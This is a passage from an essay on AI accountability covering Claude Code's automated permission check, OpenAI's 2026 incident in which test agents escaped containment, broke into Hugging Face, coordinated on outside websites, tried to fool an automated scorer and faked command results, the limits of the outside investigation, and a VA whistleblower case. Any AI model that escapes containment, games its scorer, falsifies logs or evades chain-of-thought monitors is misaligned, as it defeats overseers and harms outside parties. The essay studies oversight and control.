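Publication also does not assign anyone to examine the records, which is why Bovens does not count it as accountability. xAI has signed the safety chapter of a voluntary European code, under which companies send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that includes the system prompt and a specification of intended behaviour. At least one public body would therefore have a reason to read the prompt and ask about it. The Office would still need xAI's internal records to find out who had requested a particular edit.

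## Claude Code: an automated check replaces human approval

At xAI, a second person's approval might have stopped a bad edit to Grok's prompt. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, provides the strongest case so far for automating a review step. Users had to approve so many of the agent's actions that many users seemed to have stopped reading what they approved. In August 2026 Anthropic made software the usual reviewer instead, after a test in which the software blocked more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did.

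### From permission prompts to auto mode

A programmer gives Claude Code a task, such as fixing a bug in a website. To complete it, the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Some commands can delete data or send it to strangers, so in manual mode the agent shows the programmer most edits, commands and network connections before making them, and waits for the programmer to approve or reject each one.

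A user may see dozens or hundreds of these prompts in a day, most of them for harmless actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the prompts. Anthropic suspects approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after approving many similar requests, although a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. In Hembree's *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (2026), Amazon security executive Eric Brandwine says that people who have to approve agents' actions over and over start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

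Many users also avoided the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. For these users, the realistic alternative to an automated check was often no check.

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, uses a second AI model to approve actions. Most file reading and ordinary editing inside the project goes ahead without review. The second model reviews most other actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. The agent then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In one case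 inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

On 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*, the company has since extended the default to interactive sessions on every plan, except in organisations that have applied its settings for American health-privacy law. Users can return to manual mode with a keystroke, and administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation.

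### What people and software caught

To compare the two kinds of review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers did coding work with the agent and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also measured how auto mode handled the same commands.

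The testers blocked 143 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that 800 of the commands auto mode blocked had got past a person, and that people blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Subtraction gives the remaining figures:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
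| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If an organisation had required both the person and the software to approve each command, the two together would have missed 110 dangerous commands, compared with 116 for auto mode alone. Adding the person to auto mode lowers the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4% but brings back all the prompts. Adding the software to a person working alone would cut the misses from 910 to 110.

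The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if they had done as well on these as they did overall. The numbers are small, but the commands that were hard for the software seem to have been hard for people too. The results therefore give little support to a common reason for keeping a person beside a machine, which is that the two make different mistakes.

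People also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue can't fully explain the poor results, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. More breaks would not come close to closing the gap.

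The experiment did not test how people review only the few actions that the software flags as doubtful, because its testers saw mostly routine prompts. People might read those few actions much more carefully, or they might relax because the software has already checked them.

### How far the results apply

Anthropic was studying its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that can work for hours without interruption. An outside company recorded the testers' answers, which reduces the concern about bias, but the choice of commands affected both scores, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't list the commands. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer whose own database was at risk would presumably be more careful, but would have to catch over six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode.

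Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

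This evidence is weaker than the experiment. Nobody assigned users to a mode at random, and people who chose auto mode before it became the default may have been more skilled or had safer projects. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 24 of which involve serious harm. If the systems flag every harmful session, but flag 381 sessions in total in manual mode and 1,000 in auto mode, the harmful shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally risky. Anthropic doesn't report checking the model's grades against human judgement.

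In March the company had published a worse error rate. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic had collected these from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The company wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and that it cannot simply replace careful human review of critical systems.

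The check has improved since then. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks, some of which Anthropic never saw. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate across these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The tests did not compare the check with human reviewers.

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, auto mode did better than the typical reviewer, but this doesn't show that it would do better than a careful one. An organisation with a few experts who read each command before it runs on a critical system would be taking a risk if it replaced them because of this study. Most organisations probably don't have such experts watching every session.

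A lower miss rate could still lead to more harm if agents run for longer and so attempt many more dangerous actions. In the experiment, people let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116. On those figures, agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions before the total harm rose. That is a wide margin, but some companies now leave agents working overnight, which gives them more time to attempt such actions.

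### Do people review plans better than commands?

People who are poor at approving single commands may still be useful for larger decisions. Claude Code can draw up a plan before it changes anything, and users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users can compare a plan with what they wanted, whereas a command may be a cryptic line of code that interrupts them in the middle of something else.

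The difference suggests that people pay more attention to plans, but it doesn't show that they reject the right ones. A user who turns down a plan can ask the agent to keep planning and say what to change, so many of the rejections may be ordinary revisions. Someone could also reject a plan over taste and overlook a dangerous step in it. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in permission prompts, and a similar experiment with faulty plans would show whether people catch more problems when reviewing plans than when reviewing permission prompts.

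A trial with experts gives some reason for doubt. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to study data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. Four decisions in the analysis each had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The participants didn't know this, and they went with the agent's option 86% of the time, even though the decisions were worth judging and they were qualified to judge them. A rate of 50% would have meant that the agent had no influence.

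Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not an error, and experts might still resist plainly bad advice. The participants' explanations are more worrying for accountability. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Such an expert could later give a manager or a court a fluent and honest explanation that left out the agent's influence. A session log might be better evidence than the reviewer's own account.

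Organisations will have to choose what people review. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Reviewing the agents' plans is a sensible use of limited time. To guard against overreliance, reviewers could also write down what they expect before they see the agent's proposal.

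### Code review and shared accountability

Permission prompts are unusually easy to automate without losing accountability. The user who gives the agent its task also approves its commands, so automating the approvals doesn't remove a colleague who might have objected or given evidence later. Code review does involve such a colleague, because another programmer reads a change before it joins the shared program.

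Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025), in *Accountability in Code Review*, interviewed 16 software engineers and then held four focus groups of five or six people. Each group spent one hour on code reviews by colleagues and another on reviews written by a large language model. While writing code, engineers felt accountable for it because of their own standards, integrity, pride and reputation. Once a colleague had reviewed the code, both the author and the reviewer felt accountable. One participant said of approving a change, "I'm also on the line at that point, not just the author".

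This sharing broke down when the reviewer was a language model. Participants thought the model's comments were good, but said they could not hold it accountable. One expected to be "the only person responsible" for the code. For the same reason, another would take the model's suggestions less seriously than a colleague's. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) also found that engineers who worked with a model felt accountable to their own professional standards rather than to their peers.

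These studies were small and measured what engineers felt, so they don't show that the code got worse. Alami and colleagues' participants were also judging the technology of early 2024. Having one responsible person could help with the problem of many hands, because the code's author can no longer assume that a colleague checked the work properly. But the author also loses someone who would ask why they wrote the code that way. If the author leaves the company, perhaps nobody there can explain the change.

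Developers expect human code review to continue. Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, surveyed 100 developers at five companies. The developers reported spending a median of about three hours a week reviewing code, and 47% expected to spend more time on it over the next five years, while 23% expected to spend less. Some thought AI would write much more code for people to read, and one expected to have to review the AI's reviews too. Dorner and colleagues argue that because tools "cannot themselves bear responsibility", automation may redistribute accountability among people rather than remove it.

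Auto mode may add to this work. Anthropic says its business customers who use it produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). These customers may have been more productive anyway. But if auto mode caused the increase, three hours of reviewing a week becomes three hours and 45 minutes at the same level of care. If reviewers don't spend the extra time, each change gets a fifth less attention. Relieving people of the fatigue of approving Claude Code's actions could therefore cause fatigue in code review, where their attention matters more to accountability.

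By default, auto mode is set to stop the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, and from approving its own pull requests. An organisation can also require a person's approval before the agent submits a change. These safeguards don't ensure that the colleague who approves the change has read it.

### Who answers for a wrong approval?

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks the agent to clear out old test data, and auto mode wrongly allows a command that deletes customers' orders. In manual mode the developer might well have approved the same command, and would then have been the obvious person to blame. That approval would have provided little accountability, since most of Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands too. It would have put the developer in Elish's moral crumple zone. According to Hembree, IBM has warned that keeping a human in the loop can amount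 to "liability laundering".

When nobody clicks to approve a command, responsibility is harder to assign. Anthropic wrote the default rules and supplied the model that applies them. An administrator at the shop could have added stricter rules or turned auto mode off, but left the default in place. The developer worded the request and could have switched to manual mode. Anthropic can reply that it warned in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and that it advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The administrator can reply that Anthropic recommended the default and published evidence for it, and the developer can say that nobody asked them about the command.

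The developer's excuse grew stronger when auto mode became the default. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) describes choosing auto mode in June and accepting that any failure "was on me", but points out that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it.

The customers shouldn't have to settle this argument before they get an answer, because the shop held their orders and chose to use the agent. Within the shop, the administrator is usually the best person to explain why software was approving commands on a system with live customer data, since they could have changed that for everyone. For some uses, laws requiring human oversight may also limit which settings they can choose. But if the administrator never changed the default, there may be no record of anyone deciding to rely on the check. The shop could follow Thompson's advice and name someone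 in advance who must approve the default, write down the reasons and reconsider them when Anthropic changes the check.

Amazon has a partial answer, which Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the logs show which employee it was acting for. That employee remains responsible for what the agent does, even if they approved none of the individual steps. Hembree notes that Amazon has a commercial interest in this approach, because it sells services for running agents and human approvals slow them down. An investigator could use the logs to find out whose agent deleted the orders. But the logs would also need to show who set the rules for the automated check. Otherwise, the employee could be held responsible for a rule somebody else wrote.

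Anthropic lets users print the full list of default rules, which gives them a better view of who controls the check than xAI's incomplete prompt history gave users of Grok. But a model interprets the rules, so an investigator can't tell from the rules alone how it will treat a particular command. Auto mode usually names the rule that applied when it blocks an action, but it gives no reason when it approves one. The investigator may then have to reconstruct the reason from the session log, the settings in force at the time and the version of the model. The shop may need Anthropic's help to do this if the check runs on Anthropic's servers.

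Anthropic is also best placed to estimate how often the check wrongly approves actions in ordinary use, because it can examine sessions from many customers. A single customer would struggle to estimate this rate from its own logs, because a wrong approval looks the same as a correct one until someone notices the damage.

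## OpenAI's 2026 agent incident: detection, disclosure and outside investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had automated checks that might have caught the agents, including one similar to Claude Code's auto mode, but was not running them on these tests. Its staff also received warnings weeks before the attack, and nearly everything the public knows about how they handled those warnings comes from OpenAI.

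### Who noticed, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report released with it. OpenAI had meant its agents to work separately, but since May they had been leaving each other notes in a store of software packages that the company ran for them.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
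| Late May | An internal OpenAI team | Saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Traced a security alert to a test whose agents were using the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Found that agents had taken administrator control of the package store, and took it offline |
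| 7 July | OpenAI | Resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Came under attack, then cut off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Announced the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | Received an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
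| 20 July | Both companies | Compared evidence and saw that they were probably investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Disclosed its role to the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators | Published separate reports |
| 4 September | Reuters | Reported that agents had taken over a German website in the spring |
| 9 September | Fortune | Reported that outside researchers had found at least 12 more affected websites |

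OpenAI told the public within about a day of making the connection, but it made the connection 23 days after the 27 June alert and about eight weeks after the first sighting in May. By then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Software raised the alarm on 27 June, and the people who investigated understood a good deal of what was happening but let the test continue. On 5 July the leaders of the incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, so the earlier finding apparently never reached them. OpenAI resumed the tests two days later. As in Robodebt, a decision went ahead without a warning that someone in the organisation already had. Officials hid the legal problem in Robodebt, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone hid the June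 finding.

OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue, or say who approved the restart. It wrote in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report only that they "could have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff responded.

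### Checks that OpenAI ran on its products but not on these tests

OpenAI designed the tests to measure how well its models could hack at their best, so it switched off the filters that stop customers from using the models for dangerous hacking. That was reasonable, because the tests could not measure hacking ability if the filters blocked attempts to hack. But two other checks were also missing: auto-review, OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode, and chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes as it works and looks for signs of misconduct.

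OpenAI was already using this monitoring on many training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents. A monitor that only alerts staff would not have changed the models' scores, so the purpose of the tests doesn't explain why the tests lacked one. OpenAI attributes the gap to having historically concentrated its monitoring on internal coding rather than research.

Afterwards OpenAI tried both checks on records of the incident. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI tested. The monitoring system in use by August would have alerted OpenAI's security team more than a day before the break-in. Like Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, these results support automating the check. But they may overstate how well the software would have worked at the time, because OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitoring better at spotting this kind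 of behaviour. The system it could have switched on in early July might have done worse. The alert would also have gone to people, who had already received one on 27 June.

OpenAI has since changed what should happen after an alert. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, uses tools in tests or in reinforcement learning (training by reward). The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, somebody would have had to argue for stopping the test. Under the new rule, staff have to show that a severe alert is false before they let the test continue, which they could not have done in June because the alert was genuine.

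The company also promised clearer rules about which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. An investigator would then know whom to ask why a test had resumed. In the longer term, OpenAI wants software to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. Speed matters because the agents spread from one Hugging Face machine to several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. But responsibility for a shutdown decision would then move from the staff on call to whoever had decided which alerts were severe enough to trigger one.

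The monitoring works only if a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own evaluations, Astra's reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI came under immediate pressure to explain the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that on 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions and said the company was still investigating. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first disclosure to announce that two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, would assess how its models had behaved.

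Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them worked for METR and one for Redwood. They had planned one two-day visit at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back for two more in August, each also lasting two days. OpenAI set the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the records the investigators read came from 7 July or later, which is why critics speak of a single week.

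METR had just published its own standard for investigations of this kind, which The Decoder summarised. The access at OpenAI fell short of it in several ways:

| What METR wanted for outside investigators | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either |
| Complete records of relevant incidents | About 1,300 transcripts, covering most of the agents' activity on the main message board from 7 to 13 July |
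| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| The ability to search training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because the causes in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, how they worked together and whether the test itself contributed. None concerned the decisions of OpenAI's staff, so the investigators had no mandate to examine why people had let the tests go on, even though the 27 June alert and the 7 July restart both fell within the agreed dates. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies.

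OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from the general scope and terms of their work. For example, it allowed them 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private version had more than 100. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

The three investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models because a thousand very long transcripts were far too much for them to read. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, although that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators warn that these agents made errors and showed poor judgement, and that the investigators themselves probably did not catch every mistake.

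### Was the investigation independent?

Critics say OpenAI had too much control over the outside investigation. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for access. He wanted "dozens of properly independent people" with as much time and access as they needed. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the investigation to studying a plane crash after the wreckage is gone.

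The investigators partly concede the point about goodwill. They write in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions.

Platformer points out that nobody required OpenAI to publish so much detail. The investigators call the exercise "an excellent precedent", and OpenAI gave them more material when they asked. On their second visit, they picked random messages from about 285 transcripts, tried to trace each one to the agent that had written it, and found that most of those agents were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the test and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much larger set. An investigation that ended after the planned two days would have used less than a third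 of the evidence.

The investigators also disclosed details that OpenAI had not. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had described them in July as trying to steal the test's solutions. The investigators also searched for agents that had tried to warn a human, and found three to six that had briefly considered it but none that had done it. Some agents refused to join the attack, as OpenAI also reported, but because they warned no one, their refusals did not help staff stop it.

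In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made a command appear to return a false result, usually as a small and obvious experiment. OpenAI wrote on the same day that it had observed attempts to manipulate such records, but that none had affected the logs its monitors see. Both statements could be true if the logs accurately stored a result that an agent had faked. Still, someone who read only OpenAI's report would probably trust the logs too much.

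The investigation provided useful evidence about the agents but was a much weaker way of holding OpenAI to account. The agreement left out the conduct of the company's staff, so the investigators could not act as a forum in Bovens's sense.

### What outsiders found without access

The agreement also excluded whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. Nine days after the reports came out, researchers with no access to OpenAI's systems supplied part of the answer. Seetharaman and Satter (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported for Reuters that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German site for programmers, and used the site to share ways of cheating on tasks and avoiding detection. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd had found the edits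 while searching the web for unauthorised agents.

A moderator of the site had noticed the edits on 2 June and begun cleaning them up as spam, according to a timeline by Willison. This was seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The agents stopped editing on 22 June, apart from one burst in early July.

The date OpenAI learned about the wiki is disputed. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. The researchers suspect that some employees knew by June, because the agents stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI. Reuters' sources also said that legal advisers and others resisted internal attempts to widen OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation. The company also dismissed three of its own researchers, which raises the separate question of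 how it treats staff who object.

OpenAI said that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that incident. That is a fair reason to leave it out of the report, but OpenAI had also decided how narrow the outside investigation would be. On 9 September, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) described further finds, including a high school teacher's chemistry wiki. Volunteers were still finding new sites a day later, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

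No American law required OpenAI to disclose these incidents. The company argued that the industry had no standard for doing so and promised to publish its own framework. European law requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when, so the public could not tell whether OpenAI had met the deadline. US Representative Pat Ryan said that he and his colleague Greg Casar had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer.

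In a letter of 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal again sought answers from OpenAI (Blumenthal, 2026). He put seven questions to its chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked for replies by 24 September. He wanted a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment and a list of every website they had used to coordinate. He also asked whether OpenAI had withheld anything from METR and Redwood, when it had learned about the websites, and why it had not disclosed them. The other two questions were how Astra's technical design would affect oversight and why OpenAI had released the model knowing it was harder to monitor.

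Blumenthal's last question was when the Safety and Security Committee, which advises OpenAI's board, had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. Of his questions, this came closest to covering what the outside investigation had left out, which was what people in charge had known and done. OpenAI was not obliged to answer, because the questions came in a senator's letter and not a subpoena.

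### The Preparedness team

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI described the change as streamlining and made it while preparing for a stock-market listing.

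An OpenAI spokesperson disputed the report on 18 August, telling The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. The two accounts describe much the same arrangement, in which different senior staff are responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI added that these leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The change came within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, but there is no evidence that one led to the other.

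Specialists who work alongside the engineers may hear about problems sooner than a single, separate team would, but such a team gives outsiders one body to question about a model's overall risk. OpenAI partly addressed that concern by naming Jain, since it had not previously said which executive was responsible for this work.

### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September President Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) that the vice president stressed that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating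 them. But the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there is no penalty for missing the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that the companies had also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Some auditors may therefore start work before they know which standards to apply.

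Unlike METR and Redwood, an auditor who stayed with a company could ask about a decision like the 7 July restart soon after someone made it. How much the auditor learns will depend on the terms of the appointment. Meta, for example, cannot appoint its privacy assessor if the FTC objects. If an AI company can freely choose its auditor, set the dates and remove passages from the report, it will have as much control over the auditor as OpenAI had over its investigators, and it will also pay the auditor's fees.

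## Staff who objected: the Department of Veterans Affairs and OpenAI

The auditors that AI companies have promised to hire will depend on employees to tell them where to look, as the investigators at OpenAI did. Employees who speak up can lose their jobs. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) removed a data scientist in July 2021, about four months after he first warned that an AI tool was not working. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, two of whom had helped to investigate that summer's agent incident. Much of the evidence behind the VA objection is public, but outsiders have very little evidence for judging the OpenAI case, in which the two sides disagree about what the researchers did wrong.

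### What CAAPI was meant to save

Veterans whose military service injured them or made an existing condition worse can claim monthly payments from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The VA receives more than 1.5 million disability and pension claims a year, most of them by post or fax, according to Presidential Innovation Fellows' *VA using machine learning to deliver veterans benefits faster*. Someone has to translate the veteran's words in each claim into the department's categories, so that "ringing in the ear" becomes tinnitus, before the claim goes to staff who gather evidence.

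The Claims Attributes Application Programming Interface, or CAAPI, did the translation automatically. The VA expected it to cut three to five days from the wait for a decision and save $1.5 million in direct labour costs, according to Santiago (2026), *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*. The automation was limited, since CAAPI did not decide who received money and about three members of staff still worked on each claim.

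Babatunde Oguntade joined the VA in October 2020 as a Presidential Innovation Fellow, one of the outside specialists the federal government recruits for technology projects. He tested CAAPI and found that it made wrong predictions. He then analysed 716,000 claims and found that it slowed claims by five days on average, and complicated ones by nine weeks.

Oguntade (2021) reported related results in a blog post, *Developing a Data-Driven Roadmap*, using VA records from January 2020 to January 2021. CAAPI entered claims into the VA's system about four hours sooner than staff did, but the claims it entered took an average of 88.2 days from receipt to decision, compared with 83 days for those that staff entered. The CAAPI claims should have been quicker to decide, because they listed an average of nine medical conditions rather than eleven.

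The post also gives a reason to doubt the original promise. Oguntade estimated that each day saved at the entry stage shortened the whole process by 0.70 days. Staff took 3.77 days to enter a claim, so the most that instant entry could save was:

3.77 days × 0.70 ≈ 2.6 days

That is less than the VA's estimate of three to five days. To meet the target, CAAPI would also have had to speed up later stages.

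Claims were not assigned to CAAPI at random, so the two groups compared may have differed in ways the post does not describe. The post also does not show that the software miscoded conditions more often than people did, since the two did equally well on its measure, the number of entries staff later removed. Oguntade wrote that handling a claim in one fewer office would save nearly five days, but his formula gives about two days for a claim that goes from two offices to one. The mistake does not affect the five-day gap between the two groups, and readers can find it because he published the formula.

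The post was also milder than what Oguntade was telling his managers. In it, he attributed the delay to "possible operational inefficiencies", left out the nine-week figure and said the next version of CAAPI might be faster. He objected to the tool because it didn't work, but he wanted the VA to automate more, and he proposed a system that would go straight from a veteran's application to a decision.

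### From the first warning to the removal

In March 2021 Oguntade told his supervisor that the gains claimed for CAAPI "were not tethered to the truth". Santiago dates the blog post to April and reports that the VA approved it; the federal website Digital.gov carried it in June. The VA then put a new version of CAAPI into use "without any modification to the classifier that underpins the API". The classifier, which predicts the category, was the component Oguntade had criticised.

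In May he took the matter to the chief technology officer. By July the VA had withdrawn CAAPI, saying its model "likely does not reduce Veteran benefit decision wait times". The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer recommended ending Oguntade's contract. Oguntade had a performance rating of "Fully Successful" when the VA removed him on 7 July.

In its stated reason, the VA conceded less than Oguntade had alleged, since a tool can fail to reduce waiting times without making them longer. The department stopped using CAAPI about four months after his first warning, whereas Australian officials continued Robodebt for about five years after they were first warned. His objection may well have caused the withdrawal, although Santiago does not say whether it did. If so, the VA removed him at almost the same time as it accepted his conclusion.

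### What the Federal Circuit decided

Federal employees who believe an agency punished them for whistleblowing can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that hears employment disputes. The Board dismissed Oguntade's appeal at the first stage for lack of jurisdiction. He challenged the dismissal in the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit (*Oguntade v. MSPB*, case 25-1114), which reversed it on 22 September 2026.

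To get past the first stage, an employee has to make what the law calls a nonfrivolous allegation. They must allege facts that, if proven, would show they disclosed something a reasonable person in their position would believe was evidence of wrongdoing. The Board explained this test in an unrelated case, *Renate Gabel v. Department of Veterans Affairs*. Oguntade alleged gross mismanagement, which has to be more serious than a decision that sensible managers could disagree about.

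The court found his disclosures "detailed and facially well-supported". Because the VA handles so many claims, the judges considered it plausible that putting an unchanged tool back into use was a serious error and "not debatable among reasonable people". A concurring opinion cautioned that the ruling should not discourage agencies from experimenting with ways to clear the claims backlog. It added that the VA "appears to have been unresponsive to reasonable attempts" to raise concerns.

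The ruling settled only that the Board must hear the appeal. No judge has yet decided whether CAAPI slowed claims, whether relaunching it was gross mismanagement or whether the VA removed Oguntade for objecting. He will have to prove that his disclosures contributed to his removal. If he does, the VA can still win by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have removed him anyway. The timing and his good rating will make that harder, but the department may have reasons that are not public.

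The concurring opinion's caution is fair, because agencies need to try tools that may fail, and managers would stop trying them if every failed trial counted as gross mismanagement. But the main complaint about CAAPI concerns what the VA did after the trial produced bad results. The ruling poses little risk to an agency that measures a tool, publishes the figures and withdraws it promptly if it performs badly.

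### OpenAI's account and the researchers' account

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depends on.

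The researchers replied the following week in an open letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe what they had worked on. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, one of the two groups that investigated the agent incident, and had studied why the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor. Balesni had also worked on monitoring and on the incident. Wang had helped lead the programme that prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

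They seem to have heard different reasons for their dismissals:

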